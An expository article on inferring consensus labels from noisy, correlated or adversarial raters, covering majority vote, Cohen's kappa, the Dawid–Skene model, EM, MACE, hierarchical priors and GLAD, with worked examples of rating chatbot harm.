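# Inferring consensus labels from noisy, correlated and adversarial raters

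## Rating data and the limits of majority vote

Label aggregation is the statistical problem of inferring each item's correct label from the labels of several fallible raters, without an answer key. It arises when radiologists read the same X-rays without a biopsy to confirm the diagnosis, when volunteers classify images of galaxies, and when people or AI models grade a chatbot's text. The usual approach is to take the label most raters chose and report how often the raters agreed. Both steps rely on assumptions that real raters often violate. Since the 1970s, statisticians have therefore developed models that estimate the labels and the raters' error rates together.

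### Items, raters and true categories

Suppose a developer wants to know how often its chatbot gives harmful answers. It collects 100 responses, called items, and three raters, A, B and C, each mark every item as harmful or harmless. A rater is any person or model that labels items. LLM judges, which are large language models that grade text according to instructions, now do much of this work. Large projects rarely have every rater label every item because the cost would be prohibitive (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024, *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*). Many items therefore have too few labels for a meaningful vote.

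Models of such data assume that every item has an unobserved true category, here harmful or harmless. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, add the condition that this category must be meaningful and well defined. The consensus label is the label an analyst infers for an item from all its ratings, ideally as a probability.

The prevalence is the share of responses that are truly harmful. A rater's sensitivity is the probability that they mark a truly harmful response as harmful, and their specificity is the probability that they mark a truly harmless response as harmless. A single accuracy figure can hide low sensitivity. If 20 of the 100 responses are harmful, a rater who marks everything harmless is right 80% of the time but has a sensitivity of zero.

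In *Learning From Crowds*, Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) describe a rater as flipping one of two weighted coins. If the item is truly harmful, the coin gives the right label with probability equal to the rater's sensitivity. If it is truly harmless, that probability is the rater's specificity. The model assumes that the rater's accuracy depends on nothing else about the item. They concede that this is not entirely true of radiologists, some of whom are especially good at spotting certain kinds of lesion.

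Conditional independence is the assumption that, once the true category is known, one rater's label carries no information about another's. If *z* is the true category and *a*, *b* and *c* are the three labels, then

Pr(*a*, *b*, *c* | *z*) = Pr(*a* | *z*) × Pr(*b* | *z*) × Pr(*c* | *z*).

Even when raters err independently, their labels will correlate, since all competent raters tend to mark harmful responses as harmful. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) distinguishes this agreement from shared error. If errors are independent, raters' raw answers correlate strongly, but the correlation falls to about zero once someone with the answer key rescores each answer as right or wrong, because the raters agreed only through the truth.

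### What majority vote assumes

The mathematical case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Suppose each of three raters is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. This rises to 83.7% with five such raters and 90.1% with nine. Condorcet's theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), says that the majority's accuracy rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty if all voters are equally accurate, are right more than half the time, and err independently.

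Equal accuracy is the easiest of these conditions to break. Raykar and colleagues describe a case in which novices who all make the same mistake outvote the one true expert. Even when novices err independently, the majority can be less accurate than the expert alone. If C is right 90% of the time and A and B only 60%, the majority is right 79.2% of the time, so the developer would do better to ignore A and B.

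An analyst who knew the raters' error rates could use all three labels and still avoid this loss. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), work through a case that carries over directly to the chatbot. Let the prevalence of harm be 20%, and let the raters have these rates:

| Rater | Sensitivity | Specificity | Label for this response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 60% | harmful |
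| B | 65% | 70% | harmful |
| C | 90% | 80% | harmless |

The probability that a response is harmful and receives these labels is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. The probability that it is harmless and receives them is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. Dividing 0.00975 by the sum of the two gives a probability of 0.11 that the response is harmful. The raters voted two to one for "harmful", but the odds are nearly eight to one that the response is harmless, because harm is rare, A and B raise many false alarms, and C seldom misses a harmful response.

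Items also differ in difficulty. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, call the assumption that all items are equally hard "typically erroneous". Suppose half the responses are plain cases, on which each of three raters is right 95% of the time, and half are misleading ones, on which each is right only 45% of the time. Each rater's overall accuracy is 70%, and their errors are independent on any given response. The majority is right on 99.3% of the plain cases and 42.5% of the misleading ones, or 70.9% overall, compared with 78.4% if all the responses were equally hard. On the misleading responses, adding more raters makes the majority less accurate.

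Independence of errors is the hardest condition to secure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists causes that can correlate the votes of people who never speak to one another: shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, even a noisy room. Raters of chatbot output may also share written guidelines, and LLM judges may share similar training data. If A, B and C err on exactly the same responses, their three votes carry no more information than one, and the majority is right 70% of the time. Panels of LLM judges come close to this extreme. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes, and that its majority was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than independent judges would have been.

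### Why agreement does not identify the accurate rater

Without an answer key, a project cannot measure accuracy, so it commonly measures agreement. Raw agreement flatters raters whenever one label is common, since two people who mark nearly everything harmless will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each handed out labels at random at his or her own usual rate, then

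κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats the convention that values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong.

Suppose 20 of the 100 responses are truly harmful, and 12 of those 20 open with a disclaimer such as "for educational purposes only". A and B take the disclaimer as a sign that the response is harmless, while C reads the rest of the response. Each rater also makes a couple of unrelated mistakes.

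| Responses | Number | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no disclaimer | 8 | harmful | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| Harmful, disclaimer, C catches it | 10 | harmless | harmless | harmful | harmless |
| Harmful, disclaimer, C misses it | 2 | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| Harmless, A slips | 2 | harmful | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| Harmless, B slips | 2 | harmless | harmful | harmless | harmless |
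| Harmless, C slips | 2 | harmless | harmless | harmful | harmless |
| Harmless, nobody slips | 74 | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless |

A and B agree on 96 responses. Each marks 10 as harmful, so *p*ₑ = 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82 and κ is a respectable 0.78. C agrees with each of them on only 86 responses, for a kappa of 0.46. A project manager who dropped the rater who agrees least with the others would drop C, who is right on 96 responses, while A and B are right on 86 each. The majority vote is right on 88 responses but identifies only 8 of the 20 harmful ones, so the developer would report a harm rate of 8% instead of 20%.

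Because A and B share a bias, their errors are not conditionally independent. Each catches 8 of the 20 harmful responses. If their misses were independent, both would catch about 3 of the same responses. They catch the same 8 because the same disclaimers fool them both.

Suppose instead that the 12 responses with disclaimers were harmless and C was overcautious. A and B are now right on 98 responses and C on 88, but every kappa stays the same, because kappa depends only on the labels and those haven't changed. Telling the two cases apart requires something beyond the labels, either an assumption about how raters err or a few items whose true category someone has established by other means. The assumption can mislead, since a model that assumes conditional independence would favor A and B's labels here in either case.

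Agreement statistics count shared errors as agreement, a defect that Passonneau and Carpenter sum up as "two wrongs make a right". Two independent raters who are each 80% accurate on a yes-or-no question will agree on the wrong answer 4% of the time, and two who always give the wrong answer will agree perfectly.

Kappa also depends on prevalence. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, considered this problem serious enough to prefer estimating error rates directly wherever possible. Two independent raters with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity have a kappa of 0.64 when half the items are harmful, but 0.25 when 5% are, even though they are equally accurate in both cases. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of passages in news articles that can trigger cognitive biases, has a real example. Two trained raters looked for appeals to the bandwagon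 effect in 50 articles and agreed on 45 of them, but because one had marked only three articles and the other four, their kappa was 0.23.

Labels can contain a good deal of noise even when kappa is high. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (2009), modelled each item as either easy, so that all raters agree, or hard, so that each rater flips a coin. If two raters agree on 900 of 1,000 items, and both labels are equally common, kappa is 0.8. At 95% confidence, up to 125 of those 900 agreements could be coin flips that happened to match. If five raters are unanimous on 660 of 1,000 items, kappa is likely to be only about 0.64, yet at the same confidence no more than 5% of the unanimous labels are coin flips. The model is crude, as Beigman Klebanov and Beigman acknowledge, but it shows that the quality of the agreed labels depends heavily on how many raters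 had to agree.

### How raters fail

Most mistakes are honest errors. A rater misreads a response, gets tired, or doesn't know enough to see that a set of chemical instructions would work. Some raters lean towards one label. A cautious rater might have 95% sensitivity to harm and 60% specificity. Such a rater can often disagree with colleagues and still be very informative, because a "harmless" label from someone who labels responses harmful so readily is strong evidence that the response is harmless.

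A spammer assigns labels that do not depend on the item, so their sensitivity equals one minus their specificity. Han and colleagues give the example of 40% sensitivity and 60% specificity, which describes a rater who marks 40% of items positive whatever their true category. A majority vote gives these labels full weight, although they contain no information about the true category.

An adversarial rater gives wrong labels on purpose or is wrong more often than chance for another reason, such as reading the scale upside down. A rater with 40% sensitivity and 40% specificity, for example, is wrong 60% of the time. Such labels lose less information than spam. On a yes-or-no question, a rater who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, if the analyst knows which is which. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that when too many raters are adversarial, a model can no longer distinguish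 truth from lies. Colluding raters coordinate their labels, for instance by copying one another or agreeing in advance which responses to pass. Their agreement then looks like that of careful raters who have each found the truth.

Raters can disagree without making errors. The *BAIT* raters could read the same passage and honestly disagree about whether it supplied the cue. Walter and Irwig note that observers who often disagree with the majority are not necessarily less accurate, since they may be applying different criteria. Whether a blunt answer about drug dosage is harmful may depend on who the rater imagines will read it.

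### Where rating models come from

Three fields developed models of this kind, partly independently. In educational testing, the answer key is normally available (Assfalg and Erdfelder, 2012), so psychologists could score each answer and concentrate on estimating the test-takers' ability and the questions' properties.

An anthropologist who asks villagers about the names of plants or the causes of disease knows neither the right answers nor which villagers know them. To estimate both, Romney and colleagues took methods that psychologists had used on test questions and applied them to informants. In their model, an informant knows the answer with probability *D* and otherwise guesses among *L* options, so the chance of a correct answer is *D* + (1 − *D*)/*L*. An informant who knows 70% of the answers on a five-option questionnaire should therefore get 76% right. They estimate each *D* from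 how often pairs of informants match, then give the better informants more weight when inferring the correct answers. The model assumes that the same answers are correct for all informants, that informants' responses are conditionally independent given those answers, and that all questions are equally difficult. Romney and colleagues reported good results with as few as four informants in familiar domains.

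The terms sensitivity and specificity come from medicine, and their present meanings date from Yerushalmy's *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* (1947), which dealt particularly with X-rays. Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) later showed how to estimate the error rates of people who compile patient records, even when the true answer is unavailable.

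Walter and Irwig applied the same approach to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers had independently looked for thickening of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. All three found it in 34 men, none found it in 1,513, and they split over the remaining 145. By majority vote, 4.5% of the men had the condition, and the readers had missed 15%, 25% and 16% of the cases. The model, which did not assume that any reader or the majority was correct, gave a prevalence of 5.4% and miss rates of 24%, 36% and 25% (with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points). The miss rates under majority vote are lower partly because each reader's own vote counted toward the majority they were scored against. But the model's estimates depend on conditional independence, and Walter and Irwig noted that the data were also consistent with correlated errors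 by two of the three readers.

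## Estimating rater error rates without an answer key

Walter and Irwig estimated how often each X-ray reader missed a thickened pleura without knowing which men had one. They could do this because, when raters err independently, how often they agree depends on how accurate they are. Dawid and Skene gave the model its general form, and most later models of rating data extend or simplify theirs.

### The Dawid–Skene model

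The model describes how a table of labels could come about. Stan's *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a chapter in the user guide for the Stan statistical software, sets it out in two steps. First, each item *i* takes a true category at random, category *k* having probability *π*ₖ, its prevalence. Then each rater *j* who sees the item picks a label at random, giving label *ℓ* to an item of true category *k* with probability *θ*ⱼ(*k*, *ℓ*). These probabilities form the rater's confusion matrix. For a rater with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, it looks like this:

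| True category | Labels it harmful | Labels it harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Harmless | 0.20 | 0.80 |

If the analyst knew the true categories, estimating this matrix would be a matter of counting. Since nobody knows them, the model adds up the probability of the observed labels over every category the item might have. Write *y*ᵢⱼ for the label that rater *j* gave item *i*. The probability of the whole table, called the likelihood, is then

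Pr(*y* | *π*, *θ*) = ∏ᵢ Σₖ *π*ₖ ∏ⱼ *θ*ⱼ(*k*, *y*ᵢⱼ).

The inner product includes only the raters who labelled item *i*, so missing labels don't affect it. Multiplying the raters' probabilities together assumes that their labels are independent given the item's true category. Using the same *θ*ⱼ for every item assumes that all items in a category are equally hard. Dawid and Skene chose the values of *π* and *θ* that make the observed table most probable. On a yes-or-no question, the parameters are one prevalence plus a sensitivity and a specificity for each rater. With four categories, each rater has 12 free error rates.

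### How agreement reveals accuracy

The simplest case is a yes-or-no question on which each rater is equally accurate on harmful and harmless responses. Two raters with accuracies *a* and *b* agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Doubling this and subtracting one gives

2 × agreement − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1).

Suppose again that C is right 90% of the time and A and B 60%. C then agrees with each of the others on 58% of responses, and A and B agree on 52%. An analyst can recover the raters' accuracies from these three percentages alone. The left-hand side is 0.16 for each pair that includes C and 0.04 for A and B. Multiplying the two equations that involve C and dividing by the third gives (2*c* − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, where *c* is C's accuracy, so *c* = 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.6 for A and B.

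Two raters are not enough to determine each one's accuracy. If C and A agree on 58% of responses, their accuracies could be 90% and 60%, or both could be 70%. Adding a third rater makes it possible to determine the accuracies, provided that this rater does better or worse than guessing. A spammer agrees with everyone half the time, regardless of how accurate the others are.

Even with three raters, the calculation can be unreliable. If A and B have labelled only 100 responses in common, the 0.04 in the denominator has a standard error of 0.10. *Spectral Methods Meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) uses a version of this formula for any number of categories. To limit the problem, its method compares each rater with the two others whose agreement with each other is furthest from chance.

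When sensitivity and specificity differ, pairwise agreement no longer suffices and the analyst needs the frequency of every combination of labels. Two raters produce four combinations, whose frequencies must sum to one, so only three independent frequencies are available to determine five unknowns. Three raters produce eight combinations, which give seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns. Equal counts do not guarantee a unique solution, but Ibrahim and colleagues review proofs that three raters suffice if they have labelled enough items in common and their confusion matrices are invertible. On a yes-or-no question, invertibility means that no rater is a spammer. The solution is unique except for a mirror image in which every label is inverted, which analysts usually exclude by assuming that raters are mostly right. These results hold only if the raters err independently.

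### The consensus as a weighted vote

Once the analyst has error rates, Bayes' rule turns the labels on a response into a probability that it is harmful. Each label multiplies the odds of harm by the ratio of two probabilities: how likely the rater was to give that label if the response is harmful, and how likely if it is harmless. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log-odds of harm = log[*π* / (1 − *π*)] + Σⱼ *w*ⱼ,

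where *π* is the prevalence of harm and

- *w*ⱼ = log[sensitivityⱼ / (1 − specificityⱼ)] if rater *j* said "harmful";
- *w*ⱼ = log[(1 − sensitivityⱼ) / specificityⱼ] if rater *j* said "harmless".

If a rater has the same accuracy *p* on both categories, their label has weight log[*p* / (1 − *p*)], which is added for "harmful" and subtracted for "harmless".

Suppose half of all responses are harmful, so that the first term is zero. C, who is 90% accurate, calls a response harmful, while A and B, who are each 60% accurate, call it harmless. C's weight is log 9 = 2.20, and A's and B's are log 1.5 = 0.41 each. The sum is log 9 − 2 log 1.5 = log 4 = 1.39, or odds of four to one. The probability of harm is therefore 0.80, although the majority voted "harmless". Six raters like A would all have to disagree with C to bring the probability below one half.

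As Passonneau and Carpenter point out, this weighting also accounts for each rater's bias, whereas an ordinary weighted vote gives each rater a single weight. A "harmful" label from the cautious rater, with 95% sensitivity and 60% specificity, multiplies the odds of harm by only 2.4, while a "harmless" label divides them by 12. A spammer is equally likely to give a particular label whether the item is harmful or harmless, so the ratio of the two probabilities is one, its logarithm is zero and the label adds nothing to the sum.

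If the analyst knows the raters' error rates and the model holds, the chance of a wrong consensus label falls exponentially as the number of raters grows. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that this result depends on knowing the error rates, which in practice the analyst has to estimate from the same labels.

### Estimating rates and labels together

Estimating the error rates requires labels, and weighting the labels requires error rates. Expectation-maximisation (EM) gets around this by alternating between the two. The expectation step takes the current rates as correct and computes the probability *q*ᵢ(*k*) that item *i* belongs to category *k*:

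*q*ᵢ(*k*) = *π*ₖ ∏ⱼ *θ*ⱼ(*k*, *y*ᵢⱼ) / Σₘ *π*ₘ ∏ⱼ *θ*ⱼ(*m*, *y*ᵢⱼ).

On a yes-or-no question, this is the weighted vote above. The maximisation step takes these probabilities as correct and recomputes the rates by counting, except that an item may count partly towards one category and partly towards another:

*π*ₖ = Σᵢ *q*ᵢ(*k*) / (number of items)

*θ*ⱼ(*k*, *ℓ*) = [Σ *q*ᵢ(*k*) over items that rater *j* labelled *ℓ*] / [Σ *q*ᵢ(*k*) over all items that rater *j* labelled].

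No round can lower the likelihood. The example in the table uses 100 responses whose labels exactly match what raters with accuracies of 60%, 60% and 90% would produce on average when half the responses are harmful. Real samples would not match these averages exactly. Each row covers a pattern of labels and its reverse, with half of the row's responses in each. The last two columns give the probability that C's label is right.

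| Who disagrees with the other two | Responses | After one round | At convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| C | 18 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| A | 24 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| B | 24 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

The analyst starts from the majority vote, which labels 50 responses harmful. C called 41 of these harmful, so the first estimate of C's sensitivity is 0.82. A and B each called 38 of them harmful, so their estimates are 0.76. Each rater's estimated specificity equals their sensitivity, and the prevalence is 0.5. In the expectation step, the odds that a response is harmful when only C says "harmful" are (0.82/0.18) × (0.24/0.76)² = 0.45, or a probability of 0.31. The majority label is still more likely to be correct for these responses, but it is no longer treated as certain.

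In the second round, each response on which C stands alone counts as 0.31 of a correct answer for C and 0.69 of a mistake. C's estimated accuracy falls to 0.78 and the others' to 0.70, because the majority's answers no longer count as certainly right. This at first moves C's estimate further from its true value of 0.9. But the estimates for A and B fall more than C's, and in the sixth round C's lone label becomes more likely right than wrong. The estimates settle at 0.9 for C and 0.6 for A and B. The consensus labels then follow C on every response and are right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for the majority.

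Dawid and Skene called EM a "slow but sure" way to find maximum-likelihood estimates, and it converges slowly on this table. Near the solution, each round reduces the remaining distance by less than half a percent. An analyst who stopped after three rounds would have reproduced the majority vote. With more and better raters, ten rounds can be enough.

### Raters who labelled few items

A rater who has seen three harmful responses and labelled all three harmful gets an estimated sensitivity of 100%. If that rater labels a fourth response harmless, the formula gives it zero probability of being harmful, whatever the other raters said. Pullin and colleagues note that EM often yields such estimates of exactly 0 or 1, and that some appear in Dawid and Skene's original analysis, which used anaesthetists' ratings of the health of only 45 patients on a four-point scale.

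A Bayesian prior prevents this by adding imaginary observations to each rater's record. By default, Pullin and colleagues' software adds the equivalent of eight items per category, 60% of them labelled correctly. If the three responses were certainly harmful, the rater's sensitivity would become (3 + 4.8) / (3 + 8) = 71%. For two categories, the suggested prior in Stan's guide adds the equivalent of six items, five of them labelled correctly, which gives 89%. With so few labels, the estimate depends heavily on the prior.

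A hierarchical prior treats the raters as a sample from a population and estimates the population's average accuracy and spread from the data, together with each rater's own rates. Suppose that the other raters' records justify a prior worth 20 harmful responses, 16 of them labelled correctly. A rater who has caught two out of four harmful responses then gets an estimate of (16 + 2) / (20 + 4) = 75%, while one who has caught 200 out of 400 gets 51%, because the prior has much less effect on a long record. If the raters are much alike, the estimated spread shrinks and everyone's rates move towards the average, but the prior has little influence if they differ widely.

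Partial pooling falls between a pooled model, which gives all raters the same confusion matrix, and an unpooled model such as Dawid and Skene's, which estimates each rater's matrix separately.

### MACE

Another way to cope with sparse data is to give each rater fewer parameters. MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, does this by supposing that a rater either knows the answer or is spamming. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, designed it for crowdsourcing websites, where some people click through tasks to collect the fee. For each item, rater *j* gives the true category with probability *t*ⱼ. Otherwise the rater ignores the item and gives label *ℓ* with probability *s*ⱼ(*ℓ*), a personal habit such as always choosing the first option. The resulting confusion matrix is

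*θ*ⱼ(*k*, *ℓ*) = *t*ⱼ × [1 if *ℓ* = *k*, else 0] + (1 − *t*ⱼ) × *s*ⱼ(*ℓ*).

MACE, like Romney and colleagues' model, assumes that a rater either knows an answer or guesses, but it also estimates how each rater guesses. A rater who knows half the answers and guesses "harmful" on a fifth of the rest has a sensitivity of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% and a specificity of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90%.

On a yes-or-no question, *t*ⱼ equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one. MACE can therefore reproduce any Dawid–Skene rater who does no worse than chance, and it uses the same number of parameters. With four categories, MACE uses only four parameters per rater where Dawid–Skene uses 12, but it cannot represent a rater who confuses two particular categories and handles the others well, because it assumes that a rater guesses the same way on every item. MACE also assumes that every category is equally common.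 If only 5% of responses are harmful, the Dawid–Skene vote starts from log-odds of −2.9 and MACE's starts from zero, so with the same raters MACE will label more of the doubtful responses harmful.

Hovy and colleagues concede that people who try do not always get the answer right, but they kept the model simple to avoid overfitting. They fitted it by running EM from 100 random starting points and keeping the solution with the highest likelihood. They also tried a Bayesian version whose prior favours raters who almost always or almost never know the answer.

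On three language tasks with expert answers, the Bayesian version's estimates of *t*ⱼ correlated with raters' true accuracy at 0.90 to 0.91. Each rater's average kappa with the others correlated with it at 0.70, 0.80 and 0.13. The 0.13 came from a task where nearly everyone was right and one label dominated, which is where kappa does badly. The gain in label accuracy was smaller, with MACE scoring 93%, 94% and 99% against 90%, 93% and 99% for majority vote. Keeping only the 75% of items on which the Bayesian version was most confident raised accuracy to 98% on the first task, which was to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

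### How much pooling helps

Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (2018), fitted six models to four datasets with expert answers. The models were a pooled model, Dawid and Skene's model, a hierarchical version of it, MACE, and two that include item difficulty. Three datasets came from paid crowdsourcing, with ten labels per item. In these, raters judged which sense a word has, which of two events came first, or whether one sentence follows from another. The fourth came from *Phrase Detectives*, an online game in which players decide, for example, whether a phrase introduces something new or refers to something already mentioned. Half of its 294 players had labelled 13 items or fewer, and the busiest had labelled 3,395.

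| | Word senses | Order of events | Entailment | *Phrase Detectives* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 177 | 462 | 800 | 5,892 |
| Raters | 34 | 76 | 164 | 294 |
| Categories | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Accuracy: majority vote | 99% | 94% | 90% | 88% |
| Accuracy: pooled | 99% | 94% | 89% | 87% |
| Accuracy: Dawid–Skene | 99% | 94% | 92% | 94% |
| Accuracy: hierarchical | 99% | 94% | 93% | 89% |
| Accuracy: MACE | 99% | 94% | 93% | 93% |

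The choice of model made no difference on the two smaller datasets. On the other two, letting error rates differ between raters mattered most. The pooled model did no better than a majority vote, since neither accounts for who gave which label.

Expert answers are open to dispute, so Paun and colleagues ran a second test without them. They hid a fifth of each rater's labels at a time, fitted the models to the rest, and measured the probability each model gave to the hidden labels. On the word senses, Dawid and Skene's model came last, behind even the pooled model. It had to estimate six error rates for each of 34 raters, almost all of whom were more than 95% accurate, and it fitted noise. The hierarchical model beat both models on that dataset, and it beat the unpooled models on entailment. On event ordering and *Phrase Detectives*, its score was within a few hundredths of a log unit per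 item of Dawid and Skene's.

The hierarchical model produced poor labels on *Phrase Detectives*, even though the records are sparse, which is when pooling should help most. Paun and colleagues point to the crowd, in which a handful of excellent players supplied most of the labels and many much weaker players supplied the rest. A prior that describes one population with a single average fits such a crowd badly. They suggest a prior with more than one peak, but did not test it. Developers who mix a few experts with many casual raters, or people with LLM judges, therefore have a reason to model the groups separately, or at least to compare the result with an unpooled fit.

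*Phrase Detectives* also shows why accuracy is a poor test for spam. Seven players who confessed to spamming had a median accuracy of 55%, and some scored above 70%. Most phrases in a text introduce something new, so a player who always answers "new" is often right. This habit is visible in the confusion matrix, where one confessed spammer had an estimated probability of at least 0.92 of answering "new" whatever the true category. That player's labels therefore had almost no effect on the consensus. One good player was right on 94% to 96% of phrases in two categories but mistook 21% of phrases that describe a property for new mentions. MACE cannot represent that kind of error, which may be why it performed worse than Dawid and Skene's model on this dataset.

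### Local optima and methods with guarantees

EM finds a local maximum of the likelihood, which may not be the highest one. A bad starting point can also keep it from making any progress. If the analyst starts by treating every rater as a spammer, no label changes any probability, and every later round returns the same answer.

Analysts commonly start EM from the majority vote, or try many random starts as Hovy and colleagues did. Neither method guarantees that EM reaches the highest peak of the likelihood. Zhang and colleagues compute a starting point directly from the data. They split the raters at random into three groups and average the labels within each group, which in effect creates three raters who have seen many more items. They then count how often each combination of labels occurs across the three groups and decompose this three-way table into a sum of simple parts, one per category.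 Methods that do this are called spectral. Each part gives a category's prevalence and the groups' typical labels for it. They then estimate each rater's confusion matrix by comparing that rater with another group, and start EM from these estimates.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, given enough raters and items, a single round of EM from this start labels every item correctly with high probability. They also proved that when there are too few raters for their level of ability, every method must mislabel a fixed share of the items. But the first proof can require an enormous number of items. The requirement grows with the inverse thirteenth power of a measure of how differently the groups respond to different categories, so halving that measure multiplies the number of items needed by about 8,000.

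In practice, the majority vote proved a good enough start. In simulations with 100 raters who each labelled a fifth of 1,000 yes-or-no items, the errors in the confusion matrices after one round were six times as large from the majority start as from the spectral one. After ten rounds, there was no difference, and both mislabelled about 7.6% of items, compared with 18.9% for majority vote alone. On real data the two starts also finished close together, as these error rates show:

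| Task | Items | Raters | Majority vote | EM from majority vote | EM from spectral start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 108 | 39 | 24.1% | 11.1% | 10.1% |
| Entailment | 800 | 164 | 10.3% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Document quality | 19,033 | 762 | 34.9% | 30.0% | 29.8% |
| Dog breeds | 807 | 52 | 19.6% | 16.7% | 16.9% |
| Web search relevance | 2,665 | 177 | 26.9% | 15.7% | 15.9% |

Zhang and colleagues left open when EM is sure to succeed if it starts from majority vote. That start is faster than the spectral one. In timings that Ibrahim and colleagues reproduce, ordinary EM took 3 seconds on the document task, and EM with the spectral start took 15 minutes.

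A method's guarantee is of little use when the data violate its assumptions. One older spectral method finds pairs of items that received similar labels from the same raters, since these probably share a true category. It assumes that each rater is equally accurate on both categories and has labelled every item. In the entailment data, the average rater had labelled only 49 of the 800 items, and the method got 49% of the items wrong, about the same as random guessing.

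Three-way tables also need a lot of data, because many trios of raters have few items in common. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019) showed in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* that pairs can suffice under the extra assumption that, for each category, some rater almost never gives that label to items from another category. Suppose B says "harmful" only when a response really is harmful. B's "harmful" labels then serve as a partial answer key, and the share of those responses that A also calls harmful is A's sensitivity. The analyst need not know in advance that B is reliable. When responses are grouped by another rater's label, A's labels in each group reflect a mix of A's behaviour on harmful and harmless responses. The mix is most extreme when the other rater's label picks out a single category, so the algorithm looks for the most extreme mixes.

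The method works even when raters label only part of the data, as long as each shares some items with the reliable raters. Since nobody knows beforehand which raters are reliable, Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues suggest assigning items so that every pair of raters has some in common.

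## Adding item difficulty, discrimination and guessing

The models described so far give a rater the same error rates on every item in a category. Under these models, a rater with 90% sensitivity is equally likely to catch bomb-making instructions whether they are stated openly or worked into a short story. The item-response models that psychologists use for tests give each item its own parameters, and several authors have adapted them to data without an answer key.

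### How varying difficulty misleads the Dawid–Skene model

The three raters from the earlier example are right on 95% of plain responses and 45% of misleading ones, with equal numbers of each. Their errors are independent within each kind of response but correlated across all responses. Two of these raters are both wrong on 15% of responses, while two independent raters with the same overall accuracy of 70% would both be wrong on 9%.

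Dawid and Skene's model has no parameter for this clustering, so it attributes the extra agreement to skill. Any two of these raters agree on 70.5% of responses. If harmful and harmless responses are equally common, the formula that links agreement to accuracy gives (2*a* − 1)² = 2 × 0.705 − 1 = 0.41, so the model would estimate each rater's accuracy, *a*, as 82% instead of 70%. It would also give a unanimous label a 99% chance of being right, when the actual chance is 85%. With only three raters, the labels alone cannot reveal these errors, because the wrong accuracies reproduce the frequency of every combination of labels exactly.

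A model that includes item difficulty need only assume that labels are independent given both the true category and the difficulty. Most such models still make this weaker assumption, as *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) points out. They can therefore account for items on which all raters do worse, but not for a mistake that two raters share and a third avoids.

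### GLAD: hard items push everyone towards a coin flip

The Rasch model is the simplest item-response model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes it as depending only on the difference between a person's ability and a question's difficulty. That difference is the log-odds of a correct answer. The logistic function, logit⁻¹(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), turns log-odds into a probability, so 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 73% and 2 becomes 88%.

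The Rasch model needs an answer key. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, removed that requirement with GLAD, short for Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties. They also multiplied where Rasch subtracts:

log-odds that rater *j* labels item *i* correctly = *α*ⱼ × *γ*ᵢ.

Here *α*ⱼ is the rater's ability and *γ*ᵢ > 0 is the inverse of the item's difficulty. As an item gets harder, *γ*ᵢ approaches zero and every rater's accuracy approaches 50%. On a very easy item, anyone with positive ability is almost certainly right. An ability of zero describes a spammer who flips a coin, and a negative ability describes an adversarial rater, who does worst on the easiest items. Each rater has only one ability, so GLAD cannot represent a cautious rater whose sensitivity is higher than their specificity.

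In the earlier example, C, who is 90% accurate, calls a response harmful, and A and B, who are each 60% accurate, call it harmless. If half of all responses are harmful and this one is of ordinary difficulty, the probability that it is harmful is still 0.80. For a harder response with half the inverse difficulty, each rater's log-odds of being correct are also halved. C's accuracy falls to 75%, A's and B's to 55%, and the probability of harm to 0.67. Under GLAD, C's label carries 5.4 times the weight of A's at every level of difficulty, but all the weights are smaller for harder responses.

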